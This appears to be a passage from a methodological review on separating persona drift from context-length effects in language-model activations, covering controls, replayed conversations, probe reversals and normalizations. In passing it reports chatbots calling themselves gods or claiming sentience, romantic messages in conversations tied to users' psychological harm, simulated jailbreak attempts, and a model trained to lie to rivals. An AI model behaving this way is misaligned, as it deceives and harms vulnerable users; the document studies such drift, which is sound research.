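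Filler could make the effect of length look larger or smaller than it is in an ordinary conversation. Filler lacks the many earlier replies in the assistant's usual style that the model could imitate, so the model's character may be less stable than after an ordinary chat of the same length. But meaningless tokens probably compete weakly for attention, so filler may cause less dilution than real messages would. These errors could partly cancel, but nobody has measured either for personas.

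In a hypothetical example, a model scores 2.8 in a new chat, 2.3 after filler and 2.1 after a coding session. By the filler comparison, length accounts for 0.5 points of the drop and content for 0.2. If the same model scored 2.7 after an ordinary chat about recipes, length in normal use would account for only 0.1 points and the coding session for 0.6. If it scored 2.1 after the recipes too, the drop would not be specific to coding.

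The unrelated sessions do not settle this, because they too are records of work with a coding agent. A separate experiment on continuing coding tasks replaced filler with a session written by a GPT model, also 3,000 tokens long. This control is coherent, but it differed from the Claude session in task and style, so the comparison does not isolate persona drift, as acknowledged in the newest version of the paper. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues use coherent text throughout. They place questions from standard tests after dialogues of more than 100 rounds in which the model plays an assigned persona. Comparing dialogues of different lengths keeps the history realistic, though a dialogue about a persona is not neutral in subject.

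The choice of control matters even more for activations than for written answers. After thousands of tokens of placeholder Latin, part of each new activation reflects that text, and that part may project positively or negatively on the Assistant Axis for reasons unrelated to length or character. A persona score that fell equally after filler and after a real conversation could therefore have fallen for a different reason in each case.

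## Replayed conversations and off-topic test questions

Comparing a real conversation with filler is difficult because, as in *ContextEcho*, the two texts may differ in more than content. An alternative is to keep the conversation the same and change the question that follows it. If a model has just discussed its own consciousness for ten turns, a question about consciousness and one about sound waves both follow the same number of tokens. A uniform length effect should affect both equally.

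Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this design on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* to study whether directions in activation space keep their meaning as a conversation develops. Their main direction separates factual from non-factual answers, so it is not a persona direction.

### Fitting a factuality direction

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. With the answers balanced, a direction that only separated "Yes" from "No" would do no better than chance. The generic questions covered basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?"

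They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and read the residual stream at the answer token. This keeps the wording and length of the answer fixed and shows how the model represents an answer it would not generate itself. They then fit a logistic regression to find the direction that best separated factual answers from non-factual ones. The regression gives each answer a logit, which is higher the more factual the answer appears.

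The first version of this direction failed a simple check. The researchers put a short exchange before the questions, in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two absurd answers, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. Non-factual answers to new questions then scored as more factual than the true ones. Scores on a direction fitted to ethical questions also reversed.

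In an empty context, the factual answer is also the answer the model has learned to give, so the regression could have been tracking either. The two differ on opposite day, so the researchers added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labeled by the real facts. They then refitted the direction and used it in their later replays.

### The margin score

To summarize a set of questions, Lampinen and colleagues add up the differences between the two answers' logits:

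margin = sum over questions of (logit of factual answer − logit of other answer).

Two example questions are "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences) and "Are you a computer program?" The researchers treat a denial of qualia as factual, so the factual answers are "No" and "Yes". The logits below are invented.

| Situation | Qualia: "No" | Qualia: "Yes" | Program: "Yes" | Program: "No" | Margin |
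|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Every logit falls by 2 | 0 | −5 | −1 | −4 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Every logit halves | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 |
| The answers trade places | −3 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −5 − 3 = −8 |

A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out. If the activations shrink, a positive margin shrinks too but stays positive. A negative margin means that, on balance, the direction ranks the non-factual answers above the factual ones.

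### Two replayed conversations

The two main test conversations were transcripts that Gemma had not written. One was a published conversation with another model about that model's consciousness. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers formatted each transcript as though Gemma had taken part, then asked their questions at different points in it.

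The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same during both replays, while the margin for questions about the conversation's subject became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After consciousness replay | After chakras replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
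| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

Confusion would push accuracy toward 50%, so a score of 0% indicates systematic reversal. The 36.4% score for consciousness is less clear, because the percentages are consistent with as few as 22 questions, and a model guessing on 22 questions would score that low or lower about 14% of the time. The correct answers to the consciousness questions are also more open to dispute, which is one reason the researchers added the chakras conversation.

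In the chakras replay, the chatbot had been claiming to be a god, so identity questions were not really off-topic. This may explain why accuracy fell much further on identity questions than on general facts.

The reversal appeared in nearly all layers from about the 24th onward, where factuality first became easy to read. Gemma 3 12B showed a similar but weaker change, and the 4B model showed little. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly even with no preceding conversation, so the researchers could not use it for the replays.

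### How much the off-topic questions rule out

The control compares the change in the on-topic margin with the change in the off-topic margin. Each margin is a sum, so a researcher should first divide it by the number of questions. Suppose the average on-topic margin falls from 4 to −3 and the average off-topic margin falls from 5 to 4.5. If length lowered every margin by the same amount, it would account for 0.5 of the 7-point on-topic fall. If length shrank every margin by the same 10%, it would account for 0.4 points.

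The comparison is much less informative about shifts that affect both answers, because these cancel out of the margin. A persona score is a single projection, so the same shift would count as drift. Such a shift occurred in the consciousness replay, where all answers moved somewhat toward the non-factual side. It could have come from length or from the conversation's content.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a similar general shift in Llama 3.3 70B. They began the context with question-and-answer pairs in the voice of a historical figure, such as Charles Darwin, and then scored separate statements with a truth probe. Ten pairs lowered the score of simple, timeless facts by 3.44 and that of obvious falsehoods by 2.33. With 32 pairs, the drops were 3.26 and 2.14. Scores for statements unrelated to the figure fell a great deal,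 but roughly tripling the number of pairs did not lower them further. Several of the mechanisms described earlier would produce an early change followed by a plateau, although these pairs also had persona content.

Lampinen and colleagues' choice of layer may also make the generic answers look more stable than they are. They picked the layer where the regression best classified held-out generic questions, tested both in an empty context and after the target conversations. This favors layers where generic answers stay stable across those contexts. The layer-by-layer results reduce this concern, because on-topic questions always ranked below generic ones.

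Contrast-consistent search, a different fitting method, gave less stable results. It fits a truth direction without labels by requiring a statement and its negation to receive opposite scores. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified generic facts well in an empty context. After a long conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on generic facts. The stability of off-topic answers therefore depends on the direction as well as the model, so a persona direction would need its own test.

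The control also assumes that length affects on-topic and off-topic questions equally. Sturgeon and colleagues have some evidence against this. They compared false statements that a historical figure would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light, with false statements on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. After 32 pairs about the figure, the score of the believed statements had fallen by 0.88 less than that of the rejected ones. After neutral facts of the same length, on subjects such as Antarctica, the gap was 0.33, or 38% as large. Qwen 3 8B showed no such gap after neutral facts, and with one set of facts the difference was large and in the opposite direction.

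Text with no persona content can therefore move two kinds of statement by different amounts. Length could also interact with topic, because the model probably attends more to a conversation about chakras when the question is about chakras than when it is about sound. Each new turn would then add relevant text for the chakra question but mostly irrelevant text for the sound question. Neither possibility easily explains a complete reversal, but both make it unsafe to attribute the whole difference between the questions to content.

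### Replay and the model's own replies

A transformer computes the same activations for a text whether it wrote the text or is only reading it. Researchers can therefore replay one transcript through several models, stop at any turn and try many questions. But the transcript also determines how far the chatbot's apparent character moves, so a replay shows how a model's activations respond to a conversation that has already drifted. It can't show whether the model would have drifted by itself. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, tracked persona scores from replies that the models wrote themselves.

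To check whether this difference mattered, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. They changed the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. The on-topic margin again became negative, so the reversal does not depend on another model's writing.

Replays can still mislead when the measurement averages over the replayed replies, because the score then partly reflects the style of whoever originally wrote them. Asking a new question with a fixed answer avoids this problem.

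### Changes that reverse as the context grows

In another replay, two copies of a language model argue, one claiming that they are conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin for consciousness questions swung back and forth with the side Gemma was playing.

Length is unlikely to explain why the margin falls after one message and rises after the next. The context only grows, so an effect that increases with length or levels off cannot switch direction. The change per message would also be small. If the effect is proportional to the natural logarithm of length, a message that takes the context from 3,000 to 3,200 tokens raises that logarithm by 0.06, compared with 2.3 for a tenfold increase.

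Lampinen and colleagues take the swings as evidence that the model is playing a role rather than changing its knowledge or beliefs. The margin might also just reflect the latest message. In either case, a low reading at one turn doesn't necessarily indicate a lasting change.

The researchers saw a partial reversal when they added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user tells the chatbot that it has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its answers, and the chatbot criticizes them. The on-topic margin moved much of the way back toward the factual side but stayed negative. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The much longer conversation before this exchange had left the generic margin roughly unchanged, so the small increase in length is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers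 suggest that criticizing its own answers may have made the model less confident in general. Evidently, a conversation's content can also shift off-topic answers.

Stories changed factuality margins much less than conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed them, and a story about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious had a somewhat larger effect. The prompt for the first story asked for ten pages, which would be several thousand tokens, so a long text on a strange subject is not enough to reverse the margin. However, each story was a single reply, so the stories also had fewer turns than the conversations.

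### When a direction's meaning changes

A change along a direction can also occur because the direction represents something different in the new context, rather than because of a change of character or an effect of length. A direction fitted in short contexts captures everything that distinguished its two training sets, and those features may not occur together later. For example, if the Assistant Axis partly tracks impersonal writing, a warm reply to a grieving user will score lower even though it is still helpful.

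*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolated the problem behind the opposite-day result in a simple game. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true number is always the required answer, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. On rival trials, this probe had an AUC of 0.006, which means that it ranked them almost perfectly backward. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. It had about twice as many training examples, but its score shows that the true number could still be decoded from the activations.

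A researcher who relies only on a direction refitted late in a conversation to check whether its meaning has changed could mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. In Jayabahu's results for one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, a refitted probe scored 0.080 with rivals, while a probe kept from another prompt scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes had perfect accuracy with allies.

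Steering gives more direct evidence of a change in meaning. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". In an empty context, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely. A general effect of length would probably not cause a reversal in only one of the two conversations, but this comparison covers just two transcripts.

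The relationships between directions can also change with almost no added text. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a one-sentence instruction to respond as an American liberal or conservative. They scored 9,493 common words on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis, refitting both axes for each instruction. With no instruction, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under each persona, words nearer that persona's end of the political axis were also nearer "good", with a correlation of 0.75 for the liberal persona and 0.79 for the conservative one.

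They also tested truth probes trained with no persona and then kept fixed. The probes remained accurate on ordinary facts, except for one whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. For disputed claims that liberals tend to endorse, the typical estimated probability of truth was above 50% with no persona and well below 50% under the conservative one. This resembles the replays, where readings for claims related to the role reversed and those for unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. One sentence was enough to produce this pattern, so it does not require a long context.

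Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a related change in Gemma 3 27B. They fitted a direction to the default assistant's choices between tasks. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than benign ones along this direction for the default assistant, but 1.15 higher under an evil persona. The direction seems to track what the current persona prefers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, interpret the factuality direction similarly, as tracking what the current persona treats as true.

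On that interpretation, the direction keeps its role and the reversal is evidence that the character has changed. The same reasoning does not work for the Assistant Axis, because researchers use it to find out which persona is active. They need other evidence, such as behavior, to tell whether the axis still means the same thing.

Not all role-play changes truth scores this much. When Sturgeon and colleagues prompted models to play historical figures, the models answered in character, but false claims that the figures would have believed still scored close to other false claims. They read the activation at the end of a statement in the user's turn rather than at an answer in the model's turn, but this probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because their results were similar when they moved the statement to the model's turn. Another possible reason is that the chatbot in the replays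 had already made such claims over several turns, which could affect the scores more than a description of who it is.

### Applying the design to the Assistant Axis

No published study appears to have tracked a persona direction with on-topic and off-topic questions over a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin come closest, in two small experiments on a conversation from Lu and colleagues in which Qwen 3 32B comes to claim that it is conscious.

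In the first experiment, the model's activations were capped along the Assistant Axis only while it wrote its own replies. Scores on the replies stayed near the assistant end, but scores on the user's tokens fell almost exactly as they did without capping. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that at the user's tokens the axis represents the user rather than the chatbot's current persona. If so, what the axis measures depends on the token where it is read, and an average over the whole conversation would mix two different measurements.

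The second experiment changed the model's stored activations without changing the text. When a model writes a reply, it reuses the keys and values it computed for earlier tokens. Beckmann and Butlin shifted these along the Assistant Axis by about 15%, in layers 32 to 47 and only at the model's own tokens. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited one a "language model" all ten times. Both had the same number of tokens in context, so length cannot explain the difference. The result suggests that persona information stored in the keys and values of earlier replies affects later ones, but it does not show what put that information there.

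A full test would stop a conversation at several turns, ask an on-topic and an off-topic question, and record the persona score at a fixed answer. It should also use more than one version of the axis. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions for whether a model detects that it is being tested. Two directions built from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, compared with more than 0.99 when only the test items changed.

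The results would be harder to interpret than those for factuality, because a persona can affect how a model answers any question. A chatbot that has started to play a pirate may explain sound waves like a pirate. If the on-topic score fell while the off-topic score stayed the same, a uniform length effect could not be the cause. If both fell, the cause could be length or a general change in persona. Asking the same off-topic question after an ordinary conversation of equal length would help distinguish these two causes.

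## Comparing conversations of different lengths

A researcher who replays a transcript can decide how many tokens come before each test question, but conversations that run freely vary in length. Some users stop as soon as they have an answer and others stay for hours, so conversations that differ in outcome usually differ in length too. A researcher who compares them can mistake a difference in length for drift, even if a longer context has no effect on activations.

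### A classifier that counted turns

*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) is a clear example, though it uses message embeddings rather than model activations. In each of 7,525 simulated conversations, one language model tried to get another to break its rules. The conversation ended as soon as a judge model decided the attempt had succeeded, or after eight turns otherwise. Ozmen and Majumdar treated each conversation as a path through embedding space and trained classifiers to tell successes from failures by features of the path.

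They measured performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC). This is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half.

The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991. But successful conversations lasted 3.3 turns on average and failures lasted eight, so the number of turns alone was almost enough to tell them apart. If 4% of the successes (an invented figure) had also lasted eight turns, ranking conversations by shortness alone would give an AUROC of 0.96 + 0.04/2 = 0.98.

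Removing the turn count from the inputs left AUROC at 0.991. The classifiers relied instead on path length, the sum of the distances between successive messages, which increases with every message. Dividing by the number of messages does not necessarily remove the effect of length. Another input was the distance between the first and last messages divided by the number of messages. For a distance of 1, this input is 0.17 in a three-turn conversation of six messages and 0.06 in an eight-turn conversation of 16. "Drift per turn" would be misleading in the same way for a persona score that drops early and then levels off, because a longer conversation spreads the same drop over more turns.

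Judge ratings can also accumulate errors from earlier turns. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a judge model check conversations for unsupported claims, such as invented statistics. At each turn, the judge scored the whole dialogue so far. Scores fell as conversations went on in all four Qwen models they examined, and fell most between the first and second turns (by 7.1 to 8.3 percentage points). They suggest that early unsupported claims persist and keep affecting reliability. However, a model whose behavior never changed would also tend to score lower over time. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of containing an unsupported claim, the chance that the dialogue contains at least one is 10% after one reply and 41% after five.

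To remove the effect of length, Ozmen and Majumdar took the 2,926 conversations that had lasted at least six turns and kept only the first six turns of each. AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. From this fall, they estimate that length accounted for about 95% of the classifiers' ability to separate the two outcomes. The calculation converts each AUROC into d′, the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations:

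d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 3.35 for the full set and 0.74 at equal length, and 1 − (0.74/3.35)² = 0.95.

The estimate assumes normal distributions and compares two different sets of conversations. Successes made up 69.6% of the full set but only 21.9% of the equal-length set. Those percentages imply that nearly all the failures remained, but only about 640 of the 5,240 successes. The successes that remained were slow, and may have looked more like failures all along. Part of the fall in AUROC could therefore come from this selection.

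Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equal lengths, and treating the gap between the two as a sign of how serious the problem is. The same advice would apply to a classifier that uses activations to tell delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

### Two attempts to adjust for length

Luz de Araujo and colleagues designed their study to avoid unequal lengths. They had seven models play eight fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some dialogues and made ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, in others. The researchers cut each finished dialogue at evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions after each cut, so every dialogue contributed to every average.

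The models played their characters less faithfully as the dialogues went on, and their answers became more like those they gave with no character assigned. Fidelity was significantly lower by round 7 with ordinary requests, but only in the final rounds of interviews.

Because the two types of dialogue could differ in tokens per round, the researchers also plotted the results against dialogue length. The differences between the types remained, so unequal token counts do not explain them. This adjustment compares two kinds of content at equal length but does not estimate how much of the decline within each type comes from length. Models with no assigned character provide some evidence on that, because they also followed general instructions less well in later rounds when users made ordinary requests. Their decline cannot come from losing a character.

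The study also includes mixed-effects regressions, which estimate a common trend while giving each group, here a combination of character and model family, its own starting level. They predict the change in a score between no dialogue and the full dialogue from model size alone, in three steps. For questions about the character, each step up in size made the change 17.9 points more favorable (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 23.0), so larger models kept their characters better. These regressions do not estimate the effect of dialogue length because it was not a predictor.

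Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied real conversations, whose lengths they could not control. They collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbot use. A language model then labeled the messages for 28 features, such as whether the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. For each feature, the researchers fitted

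log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (feature present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error.

Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative position. They continued for more than 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

Controlling for the fraction completed adjusts for relative position but not for length. A message at fraction f of a conversation with N messages has N × (1 − f) messages after it, so at a given f, more remaining messages means a longer conversation. Suppose one conversation has 20 messages and another has 200, and only the long one contains a declaration of love, at its halfway point. The regression would compare the 100 messages remaining in the long conversation with the 10 remaining in the short one, even if the declaration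 had no effect on how long the user stayed.

The result therefore means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Moore and colleagues present this as a correlation and note that such topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. Using the message number instead of the fraction would compare conversations that had lasted equally long so far. A live monitor would have to use the message number, because the fraction is unknown until the conversation ends.

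### Averages over the conversations that lasted

Lu and colleagues averaged the persona scores at each turn over the conversations that reached it, so the average at turn 15 excludes conversations that ended earlier. If the longer conversations differed from the rest at the outset, the average can change even when no conversation's score does. For example, if practical conversations always score 20, personal ones always score 14, and most practical ones end once the user has an answer, the average can fall at later turns because fewer practical conversations remain.

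| | Turn 1 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical conversations (score 20) | 60 | 10 |
| Personal conversations (score 14) | 40 | 30 |
| Average score | 17.6 | 15.5 |

The average falls by 2.1 points without any drift. Selection can also hide drift. Suppose 100 conversations start at 20. If 40 of them fall to 12 and users abandon 30 of those 40, the remaining 70 average 18.9. The average would have been 16.8 if everyone had stayed.

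Similar selection may have occurred in *EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support in conversations of up to 15 turns. The simulated users often left early, mainly because the chatbot was not supporting them effectively. Among completed dialogues, the average score of one chatbot, Doubao-Pro, declined only slightly, but that average leaves out many conversations that had gone badly. The researchers count early endings as failures and plot how many conversations reached each turn, which shows the extent of the selection.

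Few real conversations reach turn 15. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that two-turn exchanges make up more than 60% of the conversations in each of two large public collections.

Subtracting each conversation's first score from its later ones would remove the false drop in the table, because every conversation would contribute a change of zero, but it would not recover drift in conversations that users abandoned. Researchers can still estimate limits on the effect of this dropout with a method called Lee bounds. Suppose that 90 of 100 therapy conversations reach turn 15 but only 60 of 100 coding conversations do. The researcher discards the 30 highest-scoring of the 90 therapy conversations, so that both groups have 60, and then repeats the calculation discarding the 30 lowest-scoring instead. If the therapy average is below the coding average both times, unequal dropout cannot explain the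 gap. This assumes that any user who would stay for 15 turns of coding would also stay for 15 turns of therapy.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) applies Lee bounds to an experiment in which some participants dropped out of dialogues with an AI. The bounds excluded zero for every effect that was significant in the main analysis, but the confidence intervals around some of the bounds included zero.

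Comparing long conversations with short ones can give a different result from comparing late turns with early ones. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, one measure of accuracy fell during conversations, but models' overall scores did not differ significantly between the 38 conversations of seven or more turns and the 162 shorter ones. Averaging over a conversation makes late drift look smaller. If a score starts at 20 and falls by 0.5 points per turn, it is 4 points lower by turn 9, but the average over nine turns (18) is only 0.75 points below the average over six (18.75). With only 38 long conversations, a difference that small is easy to miss.

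### Two series that trend together

Context only gets longer during a conversation, so any persona score that trends up or down will correlate with context length, and with anything else that changes steadily.

| Turn | Persona score | Sentences in the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 | 14 | 7 |

The correlation between message length and score is −0.98, but this does not by itself show that longer messages push the model out of character. From turn to turn, the score changes by −1, −1, −2 and −2 while the message grows by 1, 2, 1 and 2 sentences, and the correlation between these changes is zero.

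*Population Size Predicts Lexical Diversity, but so Does the Mean Sea Level* demonstrates the problem with 10,000 random series that tend to rise over time. More than half of them (5,432) had a correlation above 0.75 with the global mean sea level. When the researchers correlated year-to-year changes instead, the average correlation was zero. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) notes that false relationships can also appear between independent series that have no trend.

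Correlating changes is better at detecting effects of content than effects of length. Content can vary sharply from one message to the next, but a steady length effect adds about the same amount to every change and so does not affect the correlation.

Researchers could also pair the persona scores from one conversation with the content ratings from another. If these mismatched pairs correlate as strongly as the real pairs, a common trend is enough to explain the result. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when their probes shift slowly in the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* tested some of its results against artificially generated sessions to see what would appear by chance.

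### Tokens are not independent cases

Slow changes also make results look more certain than they are. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* explains how neurons whose activity drifted at random could appear to track the value of an action. The statistical test treated successive trials as independent, so it underestimated how much the results would vary by chance.

Persona studies are vulnerable to this error because they have far more tokens than conversations. Suppose that a researcher has k conversations with m reply tokens each, and that token scores have a standard deviation of 10. If ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between conversations, the standard error of the average score is

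SE = 10 × √[(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (k × m)].

With 20 conversations of 3,750 tokens and a correlation ρ of only 0.05 between tokens in the same conversation, the standard error is 0.50. Treating all 75,000 tokens as independent (ρ = 0) gives 0.037. A gap of 0.3 points between two groups of this size would then look like nearly six standard errors of the difference, when it is less than half of one. Doubling the number of tokens per conversation would leave the standard error at 0.50, while doubling the number of conversations would reduce it to 0.35.

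Even separate conversations may not be independent. Lu and colleagues' 100 conversations per domain used only five user personas. If conversations with the same persona are alike, the 100 may provide much less evidence about users in general than 100 independent conversations would.

Moore and colleagues calculated their standard errors by participant, which matters because one participant supplied 31% of the messages and five supplied only one conversation each. These standard errors still tend to be too small when there are few participants and they contribute very unequal amounts of data.

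### When length is part of the effect

Whether to adjust for length depends on why the lengths differ. If a researcher happened to let therapy conversations run longer than coding ones, length is a confounder, a separate influence that differs between the groups, and adjusting for it removes a false difference. But if a change of persona makes replies longer, length is a mediator, one of the ways the persona has its effect, so adjusting for it removes part of a real effect.

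Ji and colleagues encountered this second situation when they gave eight models the same tasks with and without an assigned role, such as cardiologist. The role made replies longer, especially in the four Qwen models. For those models, the researchers estimated the role's effect over all pairs of replies, over pairs of similar length, and with a regression that adjusted for the difference in length.

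| Measure (scale of 1 to 5) | All pairs | Similar length | Adjusted by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Complete, usable procedure | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Avoiding unsupported claims | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

A user who assigns a role gets the full gain of 0.965 in expert depth. The adjusted figure estimates the gain if the role did not change the reply's length, and it implies that about 63% of the full gain is associated with longer replies. This split is uncertain because anything that increases both length and depth, such as a role that suits the task especially well, would bias it.

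The small increase in unsupported claims disappeared after adjustment. It still affects users, who read the longer reply and any unsupported claims in it. Ji and colleagues therefore describe the increase as a drawback that results from the added elaboration.

The results were different for explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The odds of following these instructions with a role were 0.124 times the odds without one, and 0.127 times after adjusting for length, so longer replies explain almost none of this effect.

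Suppose a drifting chatbot becomes effusive and its exchanges average 750 tokens, compared with 500 for an ordinary chatbot. Matching the two at 7,500 tokens would compare the drifting chatbot's 10th turn with the ordinary one's 15th, which would understate the drift if its character changes a little with each turn. Matching them at turn 15 would include any effect of the drifting chatbot's 3,750 extra tokens. That is appropriate for measuring what users encounter after 15 turns, but not for finding out whether the character changed apart from length.

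The outcome can also affect a conversation's length, as in *PSYCHOPASS*, where success ended the conversation. Persona studies would have the same problem if users left when a chatbot's character changed. Keeping only conversations of equal length would then select for users who tolerated or liked the change. Adjusting for the tokens before the first sign of drift is safer, because the drift cannot have caused them.

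## Controls and normalizations that separate character change from length effects

Matching conversations on length does not help if the persona score measures something different in a long context. Researchers can correct the score with arithmetic, or collect comparison conversations that differ from the original in one respect. Arithmetic correction takes little extra work because it reuses activations already recorded, but any such correction can also remove part of a real change in character.

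In the formulas below, h is a reply's averaged activation and v is the persona direction, with a length of one.

### Dividing by the norm

The cosine score is

c = (h · v) / ‖h‖.

Using cosine similarity instead of the raw projection removes any change in norm that doesn't affect the angle. Such a change has little effect on later blocks, so removing it should lose little real signal. But the correction can hide a real change when the rest of the activation shrinks for an unrelated reason. If the assistant component falls from 20 to 18 while a change of subject cuts the norm from 100 to 90, the cosine stays at 0.20 and doesn't reflect the fall.

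The cosine score also depends slightly on reply length. Suppose that the tokens of a reply share a component of norm S, and that each also has its own independent component of norm T. Averaging over n tokens gives

‖h‖² ≈ S² + T²/n.

With S = 60 and T = 80, the averaged activation has a norm of 60.1 for a 400-token reply and 65.1 for a 10-token reply. An assistant component of 12 then gives a cosine of 0.200 in the long reply and 0.184 in the short one, although the character is the same. Averaging the cosines of individual tokens removes this difference, because every token has a norm of 100 and the result is 0.12 for both replies.

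Cosine similarity can also miss persona information. Sun and colleagues tried to identify which of 30 personas a model was playing in 15-turn dialogues by matching its activations to the stored activations with the highest cosine similarity. The AUC was 0.771 in Llama, 0.556 in Qwen and 0.574 in Mistral, while linear probes on the same activations reached 0.972, 0.733 and 0.804. Similarity between whole activations counts every dimension, and most dimensions have little to do with persona. The cosine score is less affected by this because its numerator uses only the persona direction, but its denominator still includes the rest of the activation.

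### Subtracting an average

Centering subtracts an average activation m before projecting:

centered score = (h − m) · v = h · v − m · v.

Centering with a fixed m doesn't change the size of any fall, as in the earlier example. If m comes from ordinary chats at the same turn and length, centering removes whatever fall those chats share with the conversation being studied. This is the same calculation as subtracting a neutral baseline's score.

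Centering can remove a real change of character that happens in every long conversation. If chatbots grow more casual after 50 turns on any topic, length has changed their character, yet the centered score would stay flat. An effect shared by all long conversations may therefore be a real change rather than a measurement error, and researchers can distinguish the two only by testing behavior.

Some researchers center and then take a cosine:

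(h − m) · v / ‖h − m‖.

This ratio measures how much of the departure from average lies along v, and it is unstable when the conversation's subject changes. If the assistant component stays at 2 while an unusual subject raises the departure's total norm from 10 to 40, the ratio falls from 0.20 to 0.05.

Another form of centering also removes the directions along which activations vary most, on the theory that they carry generic structure. This could remove much of the Assistant Axis. Role PC1, the direction of greatest variation among Lu and colleagues' role vectors, is close enough to the axis that projecting it out would remove at least half of the axis's squared length. The risk depends on which activations are used to find these directions. In Sun and colleagues' dialogues, the ten highest-variance directions identified personas slightly worse than the full activation did, so they were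 not mainly persona directions.

### Standardizing by token position

To standardize, a researcher collects scores from ordinary text at each range of positions p, then computes

z = (h · v − μₚ) / σₚ,

where μₚ and σₚ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that range. This removes both a shift in the average score and a change in its spread. It can also exaggerate late drift if the spread has narrowed.

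The choice of reference text also matters. Long conversations in a chatbot's logs may contain more distress and role-play than short ones. If the reference for late positions comes from those logs, μₚ already includes real drift, and the correction removes that drift.

In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), standardization created some of the length sensitivity that the study found. The study standardized neuron activations separately for each fifth of the prompt, then put padding in front of programming statements such as "for" and "return". Eight kinds of statement appeared sensitive to length. But the padding pushed the statement into a later fifth in 54% to 98% of cases, so its activations were standardized with a different mean and standard deviation. Using the same mean and standard deviation throughout lowered the index of length sensitivity by a median of 26%, and two of the eight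 kinds no longer appeared sensitive. The separate standardization therefore explains only part of the effect.

### Removing a position direction

If p is a direction of length one that tracks token position, a researcher can remove it from every activation before scoring:

corrected score = h · v − (h · p)(p · v).

The correction is zero if the position direction p and the persona direction v are at right angles. Otherwise, it removes real signal along with the position effect. If k is the cosine between p and v, a true change along v keeps 1 − k² of its size. It keeps 96% for k = 0.19, the overlap assumed earlier for Llama 2 on web text, but 51% for k = 0.7.

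*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) applied the same subtraction to two kinds of value vector. One came from replies to system prompts that named a value, such as tradition, and the other from replies with no system prompt. Subtracting a vector's projection onto the other leaves the part unique to that vector. But the two kinds also shared components that were important for making the models express the value. Subtraction removes everything two directions share, even when the shared part is not contamination.

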